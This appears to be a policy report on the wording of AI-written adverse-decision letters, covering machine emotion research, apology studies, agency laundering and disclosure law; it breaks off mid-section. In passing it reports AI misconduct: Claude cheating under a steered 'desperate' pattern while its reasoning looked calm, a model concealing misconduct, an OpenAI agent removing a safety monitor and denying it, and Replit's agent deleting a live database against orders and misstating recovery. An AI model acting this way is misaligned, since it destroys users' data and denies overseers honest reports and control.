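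Peiris points out that adding the "desperate" pattern made Claude cheat more without making its writing look desperate, while reducing the "calm" pattern made it cheat more and produce outbursts in capital letters. Peiris argues that if desperation were the cause, Claude should have seemed desperate. This isn't decisive, since a desperate person can also cheat without showing it. Peiris also discusses a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that this model's "hopeful" and "satisfied" patterns rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this odd for an emotion because the model had achieved nothing, but people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

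The most useful part of the paper is its proposal to check for emotion patterns in several episodes where Mythos Preview hid its misconduct. Anthropic had studied these episodes with a different tool, which finds patterns without searching specifically for emotions. If the emotion patterns stayed flat while patterns for concealment were active, something other than emotion would be driving the behaviour.

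*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions the first half of Anthropic's evidence. An older technique gives every word one fixed list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging these lists over a story was enough to identify the character's emotion, even when the topic was new and the story never named the emotion. For example, one of Anthropic's stories for "desperate" describes a man who faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife, and words like these often appear near "desperate" in ordinary text, which could be enough to identify the emotion. So reading an emotion from a model's activations does not by itself show that the model represents it in a richer way than these lists do. But the result concerns only reading the patterns, so it does not explain the effects of steering.

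*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) takes a position between these. It accepts that the patterns are real and influential but describes them as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions. That seems about right for regret. If Peiris is correct, a "guilty" pattern would show only that the system had recognised a situation in which people feel guilty, which would give it no grounds for writing that it is sorry. That recognition could still be useful to an agency, because a system that recognises that it has harmed someone can describe the harm accurately.

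### Training a model to hide emotion

Anthropic warns against responding to this uncertainty by training models never to express emotion. Such training rewards or penalises what a model writes, so it may remove the emotional words and leave the underlying patterns in place. The model would then have learned to hide its internal states, and it might come to hide other things its developers need to see. This is a concern because, in the steering experiments, the "desperate" pattern could push Claude to cheat while its reasoning still read as composed and methodical.

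Peiris's argument about monitoring models for dangerous behaviour also bears on this warning. Peiris thinks that steering a model toward calm may change its tone without changing what drives its behaviour. Both sides therefore expect that a model's tone can change while its underlying driver does not. They disagree about whether that driver is an emotion or a reading of the situation, but developers would have reason to worry about failing to detect either.

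The warning is weaker as an objection to plain decision letters. Anthropic presents it as a risk, not as something it has observed. It also concerns training, whereas an agency that tells a finished model to leave feelings out of a letter isn't changing the model. A civil servant who keeps her distress out of official letters isn't concealing it, as long as she can tell her manager that a case troubles her. The agency could similarly let its software flag a file to staff. Anthropic also cautions against taking a model's emotional expressions at face value, so its warning doesn't support having a model write "I deeply regret this decision".

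### How well models report their own states

Even if an AI had a state resembling regret, its report of regret would be worth little unless that state had caused it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested at Anthropic whether models' reports depend on their internal states. He told models that he might plant a concept in their activations, did so in some trials, and asked whether they noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, noticed and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it hardly ever reported one when he had planted nothing. So models have some access to their own states, but that access is unreliable. More capable models tended to do better, and the models of late 2026 may have improved on this figure.

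A model can give a plausible account of its internal processes even when it has no access to them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school. It had learned that explanation from human text, separately from how it learned to add.

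An AI's reports can also be wrong about its actions, which are much easier to check than feelings. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent of its own, after removing a safety monitor, had falsely denied it.

### The coding agent that "panicked"

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies called SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. He had told the agent to make no changes without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. When Lemkin demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had seen empty results from the database and "panicked instead of thinking". He posted the exchange on X, and news reports around the world repeated the confession.

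Anthropic later found that a desperation-like pattern in a model's activations can make it cut corners, so the agent's claim that it "panicked" is less absurd than it seemed at the time. But nobody measured the agent's activations when it deleted the data. It wrote "I panicked" afterwards, in reply to an angry user who had asked what went wrong, and people commonly write that in the same position. The agent would probably have written something similar whether or not a panic-like state had caused the deletion.

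The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he then restored it. Its statements about its state of mind are harder to check, and they deserve little trust given that it was wrong about the database.

The confession was also a poor guide to preventing another deletion. The agent could destroy the data because it had access to the live database, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced in response that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. He would have had reason to do this even if the agent had been calm. If the agency's software told the woman that it had "got flustered" by her file, she likewise wouldn't learn why it had missed her diabetes. She could learn that from a log showing that the software never read the diagnosis field.

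### Three meanings of "having something at stake"

Even if an AI has no good grounds for reporting regret, that alone doesn't show that it has nothing at stake. Someone can have a stake in a decision by feeling distress at the harm it does, by being exposed to its consequences, or by being answerable for it. A doctor who gives the wrong drug may be distressed, lose her job and have to explain herself to a regulator.

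| Kind of stake | What an AI might write to disclaim it | Can it say this truthfully? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling the harm | "I feel nothing about your evenings." | Nobody knows enough to say so. |
| Exposure to consequences | "I will not lose any care because of this decision." | Yes |
| Answerability | "I cannot be held to account for this decision." | Yes for the systems of 2026, but it misleads unless the letter names who can be. |

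Anthropic's study doesn't support the first denial any more than it supports "I deeply regret this". Many people are confident that current models feel nothing, and they may be right, but a public agency can cut somebody's home help without taking a position on this.

Denying exposure to the consequences is much safer, but the denial should still be narrow. "Nothing will happen to me" could be false, since the agency might correct or replace a system that makes bad decisions. "I have nothing to gain" is worse, because the woman would take it to mean that the decision was disinterested, when the agency may have designed the system to save money.

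The third denial is accurate but incomplete. If the woman reads only that the software isn't answerable, she may conclude that nobody is. The Arkansas nurses who told people that the computer had cut their care hours left them in much the same position.

### Should a decider be able to stand in her place?

Some writers think that AI's lack of stakes is a reason to keep it from making certain decisions at all. The American law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way. The jurors and judge in a trial could one day be defendants themselves. In a democracy, they argue, this keeps judgement between equals. A machine can't take the defendant's place, so its judgement isn't between equals, even if it decides more accurately than any human.

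The argument mainly concerns the courts, but it suits home care rather well. Most officials will never stand trial, whereas almost any of them could grow frail and need help getting to bed. An official who sets the rule for evening visits may therefore be subject to it herself one day.

Critics can reply that the reversal is often only theoretical. A healthy official of 35 with a good pension may not imagine herself in the woman's position, and a person who can imagine it may still be harsh. The woman might also prefer an accurate machine that awards her 20 hours to a fellow citizen who mistakenly awards her 12. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could accept all of this, because they are describing a relationship between citizens, not a way to get better results. The main disagreement is over whether that relationship is worth some loss of accuracy. The answer probably depends on the decision,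 and the relationship seems worth more when the decision involves judging a person than when it only involves adding up her hours.

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2022) argue in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* that good medical care needs emotional empathy, in which the patient's situation moves the carer. Being moved helps a doctor notice what matters to the patient and ask about it, and it gives the patient a reason to trust the doctor. An AI might identify an emotion correctly, but on their view it can't be moved by that emotion, so it can't replace a human in this part of care.

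Functional emotions complicate this argument a little. If an "afraid" pattern grows stronger as a dose becomes more dangerous, something inside the model may partly do what Montemayor and colleagues say feeling does, which is direct the reply toward what is urgent. But other results fit their doubts. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the "loving" pattern as Claude prepared to answer eight different messages. It rose every time, whether the user had just lost a job after 15 years or had learned that honey never spoils. Because the pattern also rose for the fact about honey, its rise after the job loss doesn't show that the loss moved Claude.

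Both arguments support giving the woman access to a person who can reconsider the decision. Better wording from the AI cannot answer either argument, and telling her that it could never be in her place only describes the problem.

### OpenAI's rules on pretending and denying

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, includes an example in which a user feels a bit sad and asks how the model is doing (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI marks two replies as violations. In one, the model says that cosmic rays have been flipping its bits and getting it down, which OpenAI labels "Pretending to have feelings". In the other, the model says that it is a large language model and doesn't have feelings, which OpenAI labels "Not natural or empathetic". In the approved reply, the model says that it is "chugging along as always" and that it is sorry the user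 feels down, then turns the conversation back to them.

OpenAI's objection to the second reply concerns manners rather than truth. A separate passage addresses truth by telling the model not to make confident claims about its subjective experience "or lack thereof", and not to raise the subject unprompted. If a user presses, the model should acknowledge that the question is open. Flatly answering that it is not conscious and has no emotions is a violation. Under this passage, a system built on OpenAI's model shouldn't volunteer "I feel nothing about your care" in a letter.

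The same version allows ordinary sympathy. One approved reply begins "I'm really sorry you're going through this", although OpenAI forbids even white lies meant to make someone feel better. The company apparently treats such phrases as courtesies. However, none of these examples involves a model that has just decided against the user.

OpenAI has since rewritten the document. It added a section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). On 29 October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty now includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

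The revision also dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. The sad user was an example of conversational style, so it is safer to treat the two labels as OpenAI's position in 2025 than as a current rule. The new values still support a similar approach. Honesty about uncertainty counts against both "I regret this" and "I feel nothing", and attention to the person's circumstances counts against a letter that omits what she will lose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, but he regretted the removal of sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious, and thought that loving humanity was never a matter of style.

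The Spec protects the woman less than it may seem to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a target, not a claim about how models already behave. In the 2025 version, the rules on feelings were defaults that a business using the model could override. An agency could have instructed the model writing its letters to express deep regret, and would then have been responsible for the result.

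OpenAI describes its recommended answer on consciousness, that the question is open, as "a practical choice we made as the default behavior". So an OpenAI model that gives this answer may be following its training and not reporting anything it has found in itself. The same is true of a model trained to deny having feelings. Someone who wants to know whether an AI regrets a decision can't find out by asking it.

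### What the woman would gain from a stakes disclosure

The AI could disclose only that the decision won't affect it, for example by writing "I will not live with the results of this decision". That could correct an impression that the writer shares her situation, and it might prompt her to ask whether any person has considered what the cut will do to her evenings. If no one has, she has a reason to request a review.

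An AI that says it has nothing at stake could also sound indifferent. A friend who said "Well, I won't have to live with it" would be telling the truth, but the person who does have to live with it would be right to resent the remark. Like the surgeon's remark about a sleepless night, the AI's statement draws attention away from the person who was harmed.

A less obvious danger is that "I have no stake in this" may reassure her. It could strengthen the common assumption that machines have no selfish motives, and make the decision seem impartial even though it saves the agency money. She would then be less likely to appeal, although the disclosure was meant to make her more careful. None of the experiments on machine apologies and sympathy tested such a sentence, so nobody knows which reaction would be more common.

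Telling her that software set her hours gives her most of what she could learn from the disclosure, because she can then work out for herself that she, not the software, will be alone at bedtime. She can't work out whether an official checked the result or who can change it, so those facts deserve the space more.

The system has more reason to talk about itself if she asks. Suppose she types, "Do you even care what happens to me at night?" into the agency's chat service. Ignoring the question would be evasive, and "Of course I care" would claim a feeling the system can't confirm. It can say that it has no reliable way to tell whether it feels anything and that it won't live with the consequences of the decision. It can then return to what happens to her at night, which is what she was asking about.

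## Who owes the apology, and what does the law require the message to say?

If the software overlooked the woman's diabetes, the agency owes her the apology. It chose the software, wrote the rule that turns an assessment into a number of hours, and can restore what she lost, so it has the standing Smith's list requires.

The software vendor may share the blame, as happened in Arkansas. But the vendor can't change the woman's award, and the agency could have tested the product before relying on it. If the agency simply blamed the vendor in its letter, she would have to pursue a company she had probably never heard of. The agency is better placed to put things right with her first and recover its costs from the vendor later.

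### Air Canada and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is a well-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its software's words. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died. The chatbot replied that they could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date. Moffatt booked the flights and claimed within a week, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline also offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt said they had not accepted.

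Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot just part of the website, and thought the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The order came a year after the airline's admission.

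A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, and this chatbot gave wrong information rather than making a decision. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms it never produced. Still, if the agency's software wrote "Your 20 hours will resume on Monday", the agency would find it hard to disown the promise. An organisation should decide what it is willing to do before its AI makes an offer. The organisation may also worry that an apology from its AI will count as an admission, since many US apology laws cover only medical care.

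### Agency laundering

An organisation can also avoid answering for a decision without involving a court. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject but fears her colleagues' anger. She hands the decision to a committee that she knows will abolish the subject. When colleagues complain, she replies that it was the committee's decision. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, by analogy with money laundering, and they think algorithms can serve the same purpose as the committee.

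Their definition has five conditions. Suppose the agency's software writes to the woman, "I deeply regret that I have had to cut your hours."

1. The organisation is morally responsible for some matter. Here, the agency is responsible for home-care awards.
2. It gives something else a part in causing the result. The agency has software set the hours.
3. It attributes morally relevant qualities to that thing, such as neutrality or reliability, whether openly or by implication. "Deeply regret" suggests a conscientious decider who weighed her case.
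4. This obscures how far the organisation itself caused the result. "I have had to" makes the software look like the source of the cut, although the agency wrote the rule.
5. The organisation therefore fails to account properly for what happened. The woman doesn't learn why the agency stopped paying for her evening help.

The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the chair had set up a real committee because she believed in democratic government, she would only need to explain why she had set it up. Likewise, the agency can let software set hours and even write "I set your hours at 12", as long as the letter also explains the agency's rule and names someone who can change the result.

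Laundering is possible even when the decision is right. If 12 hours is the correct award, the woman is still entitled to ask the people responsible for their reasons. An AI that expresses regret draws her question to itself, though it can't answer for them. Rubel and colleagues add that resentment is not a reasonable reaction to a machine, but an AI that says "I deeply regret" invites her to resent or forgive it.

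An apology would achieve little without the power to correct the mistake, as a case in Houston shows. The city's school district used a private company's software to score teachers, and in the first three years the district removed between 20 and 25 per cent of those rated ineffective. It told teachers that it couldn't correct one person's score without paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. The teachers sued, and a federal court agreed that the district had violated their right to due process.

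In contrast, Rubel and colleagues think the Wisconsin Supreme Court prevented laundering when it ruled on the sentencing of Eric Loomis. The court let judges consider a risk score from software called COMPAS, but required them to support the sentence with independent factors. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge that this safeguard is imperfect, because the judge who sentenced Loomis may have looked for reasons that matched the score. An official who signs the woman's letter could do the same, so a signature means little unless the official has examined her file.

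Even if nobody foresaw the error, somebody decided to use unpredictable software on people who need care. The agency might reply that nobody could have predicted what a learning system would do, and some philosophers accept that such systems can create a "responsibility gap", in which no person is responsible for the outcome. Rubel and colleagues don't rule this out, but they warn that claiming a gap can itself be a form of laundering.

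### Organisations have no feelings either

A defender of letting an AI express regret could object that a benefits agency feels no more than its software does. If people accept "We are sorry for our mistake" from the agency, it seems unfair to reject "I'm sorry for my mistake" from the AI.

Helmreich's account suggests that an agency's apology depends more on its commitments than on anyone's feelings. An apology from the software commits nobody unless the agency agrees to be bound by it, and then the agency might as well apologise itself.

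Philosophers disagree about whether a group can be morally responsible, but neither answer makes the software responsible. Rubel and colleagues think it plausible that a group can be, because groups can act for reasons and people do resent or admire them. If they are wrong, the responsibility belongs to individuals within the group, who owe the woman an account.

The objection shows that lack of feeling isn't enough to disqualify an AI from apologising. But it doesn't justify organisations using emotional language. If the agency's apology works because the agency can repair the harm, "we are heartbroken" adds nothing to it.

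### Apology emails to Uber riders

Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, tested the effects of automated company apologies, with and without repair, on 1.5 million Uber riders in the United States whose trips had run late, generally by at least 10 to 15 minutes. Without either, riders with very late trips tended to spend 5 to 10 per cent less with the company afterwards.

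An hour after the trip, Uber sent riders one of three apologies or none, each with or without a $5 coupon. One apology included "we hate that your latest trip fell short", another included the admission "that's our fault", and the third included a promise that Uber was working on more reliable arrival times. The team then tracked each rider's spending for 84 days.

After adjustment for differences between riders, an apology without a coupon had no clear effect on spending in the first week and a slightly negative effect by the end of the 84 days. A coupon raised first-week spending by about 1.5 per cent, after subtracting its cost, whether or not it came with the basic apology.

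Repeated apologies could backfire. After a second late trip, another apology and coupon made no significant difference. After a third late trip, riders who received a third apology and coupon spent less than those who had received only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues think an apology works like a promise, which the next late trip breaks. In line with this, the benefit of a coupon disappeared within three months if the email had included a promise to do better.

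The experiment is weaker evidence about wording than its size suggests. Riders opened only about 30 per cent of the emails, so many never saw the apology. None of the three texts included the word "sorry", and the team left out an apology based on empathy because they thought empathy would be too hard for a corporation to convey by email. Money isn't always more effective than an apology, either. In a study of an online auction site that Halperin and colleagues discuss, a plain apology did better, though the seller had offered the money in return for a changed rating, which customers may have seen as a bribe.

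Spending is also a poor measure of whether a company has treated someone fairly. Unlike a rider, who can switch to a competitor, the woman can't get her home care elsewhere, and getting to bed safely matters much more than a $5 coupon. The result on repetition probably applies best to her case, because if the agency keeps making mistakes in her assessments, she has good reason to trust each new apology less.

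### The legal minimum

Some laws require an organisation to give people certain information after an adverse decision. The table compares four sets of rules as they stood in December 2026. None of them requires regret, sympathy or an apology.

| Rules | Status | What the organisation must disclose | Access to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit refusals (Regulation B) | In force | The decision, and its main reasons or the right to ask for them | Contact details, but no right to human review |
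| The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | In force | The use of automated decision-making, the logic involved and the likely consequences | A right for some fully automated decisions |
| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | Practical effect unclear before December 2027 | On request, the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No separate right |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | The decision, the software's role and the person's rights | Review on request, if "commercially reasonable" |

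### Credit refusals in the United States

US lenders have 30 days to respond to a completed application. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, explains their duty to give reasons for a refusal. The reasons must be the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If a scoring system marked someone down for the age of their car, the lender must say so, even if it seems odd. Telling applicants only that their score was too low isn't enough. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason and leave the applicant to guess what was wrong with it.

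Lenders may word the refusal however they like. The regulation's optional sample letters, which CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002* reproduces, vary in tone. One is a bare checklist, another includes "we regret that we are unable to approve your application", and a third begins its refusal with "we are sorry to advise you". Every letter that expresses regret does so on the lender's behalf, using "we", including the letter for applications that a scoring system has processed.

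Several of the letters also state that the credit bureau "played no part in our decision", although its report influenced the result. This makes clear to applicants that the lender made the decision and can't shift responsibility for it to the company that supplied the data. The agency could use a similar sentence about its software vendor.

Stock phrases can mislead applicants about how a decision was made, as well as about feeling. One of the sample letters says that the lender "carefully considered" the request. The official letter for scoring systems, in the CFPB's *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022), omits this phrase and explains that the application did not score enough points. But Oracle's *Adverse Action Notice*, a template with blanks for software to fill in, contains both "carefully considered" and "we regret". If a program refused the loan in a second and nobody read the application,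 "carefully considered" is a more serious fault than "we regret", because an applicant who believes it might decide not to challenge the refusal.

The CFPB issued two circulars giving lenders more specific guidance about AI, but withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In the first, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault, it warned lenders that they couldn't excuse a failure to give reasons by arguing that their technology was too complicated to understand. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), addressed lenders who use AI and rely on the checklist of sample reasons. Lenders must still give reasons, and the notes to the sample letters still include a warning not to tick the nearest reason if it isn't the real one.

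These rules don't cover home care. A US public agency has separate constitutional duties to give notice, and Ethel Jacobs won part of her case in Arkansas on that basis.

### Explanations under European law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions where a contract requires the decision, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would more likely rely on a law, which must contain suitable safeguards.

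Organisations might try to avoid these duties by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend.

In February 2025, the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an account they could understand of how the system had actually used their data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complex formula would not. People in Binns's study tended to prefer explanations of how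 different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must submit them to a court or regulator, which weighs them against the person's right to know.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act would add a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. It can apply even when a human makes the final decision, as long as that person relies on output from one of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the act. These include systems that public authorities use to grant or reduce essential benefits and, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

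The date Article 86 takes effect is less clear. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed sections. Until a court or the legislators settle this, a person who relies on Article 86 alone may not succeed.

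### Colorado's new law

The governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) in May 2026, replacing the state's broader 2024 AI law. It should take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it.

The law covers decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits, among others. Cutting the woman's care from 20 hours to 12 would count as an "adverse outcome" because it materially reduces a service. Within 30 days, the organisation would have to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and explain how she could correct her data and request a review. But the law applies to a "person doing business in Colorado", so a public agency might argue it is exempt.

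Under its definition of human review, the reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, training for the task and enough information to understand the software's output. They must also consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's recommendation. But the organisation only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable", so people may not get one when it would be expensive. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rights.

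The law sets few requirements for the wording of the message. It doesn't explicitly require the notice to give reasons for the decision, so an organisation could tell the woman that software helped set her hours at 12 without mentioning her evenings. The law also excludes the mere "communication of decisions" from its scope, so it wouldn't cover software that only wrote the letter, whatever the letter's tone.

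### Rules against posing as human

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, developers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This would cover the agency's chat service, but it is less likely to cover a letter, because the woman isn't interacting with the software when she reads it.

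US states have concentrated on chatbots. Maine requires businesses to disclose that a chatbot isn't human if it could otherwise mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is. That could cover a conversation about a refused refund or insurance claim. California and New York have passed disclosure rules for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, but these rules exempt ordinary customer-service systems.

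All these rules concern whether people know they are dealing with a machine, and an AI can admit to being one and still write "I deeply regret this decision". Rules that China's internet regulator first drafted in December 2025 come closer to the question of feeling, but they address services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally, and a benefits notice hardly does either.

General rules against deception might apply in an extreme case. The EU AI Act bans deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's choices and cause significant harm, and US consumer law forbids businesses to mislead customers about things that matter to their decisions. A company that had its AI claim to feel regret in order to discourage appeals could conceivably break either law. But a regulator would have to show that the words were likely to affect what people did.

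## What should the message say?

The law leaves most of the wording to the organisation that sends the message. This report proposes the seven norms below for messages about adverse decisions that an AI makes or announces. They draw on the evidence about apologies, bad news and machine sympathy, but nobody has tested them as a set.

1. State the decision at the start, and make clear who answers for it.
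2. Name the concrete loss, such as the evening visits, as well as the change in hours.
3. Give the reason that actually produced the decision, including the rule and the fact it depended on.
4. Explain what the person can contest, how, by what date and with which human. That human must be able to change the result.
5. Offer whatever help exists, and promise nothing that nobody has arranged.
6. Claim no feeling that the speaker has no grounds to report, and don't deny having feelings either.
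7. Disclose the AI's part briefly, at the point where the reader will want to know about it.

The fourth norm will probably cost the most, because the agency has to pay somebody to answer the telephone and reopen files.

### Where to put the bad news

Textbooks on business writing used to recommend delaying a refusal. Jablin and Krone (1984) reported that most experts wanted a "buffer" of one or two opening paragraphs. Ohio State University's *Up-Front Rejection The Best Policy For Most Refusal Letters* (1999) describes two experiments in which the university's Kitty Locker tested this advice. She gave 886 students a letter refusing them credit at a furniture store and 663 others a rejection from a graduate school. Some letters opened with a buffer and others with the refusal. Half of the credit letters also ended by encouraging the reader to shop at the store.

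Locker concluded that buffers and cheerful endings may annoy readers, who usually see through them. Surprise mattered more, since students who hadn't expected the refusal reacted worst in both experiments. Rejection by the graduate school also hurt them more when they had few other offers. The woman whose home help the agency is cutting has no other offer of help, so the agency should at least avoid surprising her. The nurse who assesses her could tell her beforehand that her hours may fall.

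An earlier study, *Buffers in Bad News Messages and Recipient Perceptions* (Limaye, 1988), found that the position of the refusal had little effect on how people saw the sender, but that offering alternatives or solutions preserved goodwill. Neither study is a reason for the agency to hide the cut in the third paragraph.

A very short introduction may still help. According to IBTimes UK, Alan Manning and Nicole Amare showed 145 people pairs of messages containing the same bad news, and people mostly preferred the direct version. Quartz's *The best thing to do when giving bad news* reports that for a firing or a break-up, they liked one opening sentence, such as "We need to talk", followed immediately by the news. Jackson (2017), in *The Good Way to Deliver Bad News*, adds that people accepted a longer introduction only when the news challenged their beliefs or sense of identity. For the woman's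 letter, a heading such as "About your home help" would be enough.

### What counts as a good reason

Janssen and Jansen (2013), in *Quantity versus quality*, tested reasons more thoroughly. They asked 175 Dutch adults to imagine that their laptop had been stolen on holiday and that they had claimed for it more than a year later. Each person read a refusal from the insurer that gave no reason or one to three reasons, either all strong or all weak. Strong reasons cited a policy term that plainly applied, such as the one-year limit for claims, while weak reasons were open to argument, such as that the owner had left the laptop unattended by the pool. A second experiment, with 225 people, used a stolen camera.

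| Persuasiveness of the refusal (1 to 7) | No reason | Weak reasons | Strong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 2.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Camera | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.7 |

Two reasons persuaded people better than one, but a third did not reliably add to the effect. In the camera experiment, 200 of the participants who read reasons wrote down their thoughts. Of those who read strong reasons, 68 per cent agreed with the refusal and 11 per cent disagreed. Of those who read weak reasons, 13 per cent agreed and 62 per cent disagreed.

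All the letters, including those that gave no reason, ended with "We regret having to tell you this." The experiments therefore can't show what effect this sentence had, but it didn't make up for a missing reason.

Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, found a similar pattern when software makes the decision. They asked 138 people to imagine that AI systems at five banks had refused them a home loan, and every letter again expressed regret. On a five-point scale, people rated the refusal's fairness about 2.1 when the letter gave no reason, 3.0 when it named a factor such as low income, and 3.3 when it advised them what to change. Advice to borrow 10 per cent less made the bank less attractive than advice to earn 10 per cent more, perhaps because people had imagined needing the whole sum.

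Such advice needs care in a benefits letter. "You would get 20 hours if you could not get to bed alone" is useful if it prompts the woman to correct her assessment, but absurd as a goal. The letter should tell her which evidence could change the result. Langer and Valera also warn that someone who follows the advice and is still refused may react especially badly, so the agency has to honour the advice it gives.

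Explanations seem to help even when a chatbot declines to answer a question. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people viewed refusals less negatively when the AI explained them, although explanations made no clear difference to people with little need for definite answers.

Giving a reason also helps people find mistakes. One of the job seekers who advised Bhattacharya and Verbert had applied for a manager's job and received three rejections. The applicant contacted the hiring manager on LinkedIn and learned that the recruiter had seen no experience of managing people, because the recruiter didn't understand what a "staff engineer" does. If the first rejection had included the reason, the applicant could have corrected the mistake then.

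### "I'm sorry" inside a refusal

In *When Saying Sorry May Not Help*, Freedman, Burgoon and colleagues (2017) studied apologies in social rejections, such as turning down a date or a request to share a flat. They asked 1,096 people to write a good way of refusing, and 39 per cent included an apology. Other people rated the refusals with apologies as somewhat more hurtful, on average, than those without. But people may have apologised more when writing something harsh, so this result alone is weak evidence that apologising makes a refusal hurt more.

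The team therefore ran an experiment in which each student chatted briefly with an actor posing as another participant. The actor then said, "No. I don't want to work with you," and for half of the students added, "I'm sorry." Each student then chose how much hot sauce the actor would have to eat, knowing that the actor hated spicy food. Students who had heard the apology served 5.8 grams on average, compared with 3.2 grams for the others. A repeat with 236 students found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance.

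In a further study, people watched a video of someone refusing to share a flat again. They thought an apology would put more pressure on the rejected flatmate to express forgiveness, but wouldn't make the flatmate feel more forgiving or less hurt. *Softening the Blow of Social Exclusion* attributes this pressure to the convention of answering an apology with "that's okay".

These results may not apply to the woman's letter, because the actor in the experiment gave no reason and a benefits agency differs from a classmate. But a cut in hours is also deliberate, and Freedman and colleagues suspect that apologies do badly when people think the other party could have chosen differently. This is another reason to put any "sorry" after the explanation, and a reason to leave it out if it would only fill space.

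### Three poor letters

Suppose the woman has recovered from her hip operation and the cut is correct. The first letter is cold:

> The agency has completed a periodic review of your case under section 4.2 of the Home Support Scheme. Your entitlement is 12 hours per week, effective 1 July. This award replaces all previous awards and reflects the information on your record at the date of review. You must report any change in your circumstances. Failure to do so may result in an overpayment, which the agency may recover. Information about the scheme, including appeals, is available on the agency's website. Do not reply to this message.

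The message doesn't mention her evenings, so she may not learn what "12 hours" means until the aide stops coming. It includes a threat but gives no reason and no name.

A letter full of performed feeling is no better:

> This news is very hard for me to share. I have spent a long time with your file, and I truly understand how much your evenings mean to you. It breaks my heart to tell you that I have had to reduce your home help to 12 hours a week from 1 July. I deeply regret this decision and wish there had been another way. You are not alone. If you would like to talk about how you are feeling, I am always here for you.

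She will be alone at bedtime. The phrase "another way" suggests that the agency looked for an alternative, but the software may have processed her file in seconds. The letter offers her a conversation about her feelings but doesn't tell her how to appeal.

An anxious legal department might prefer a third version:

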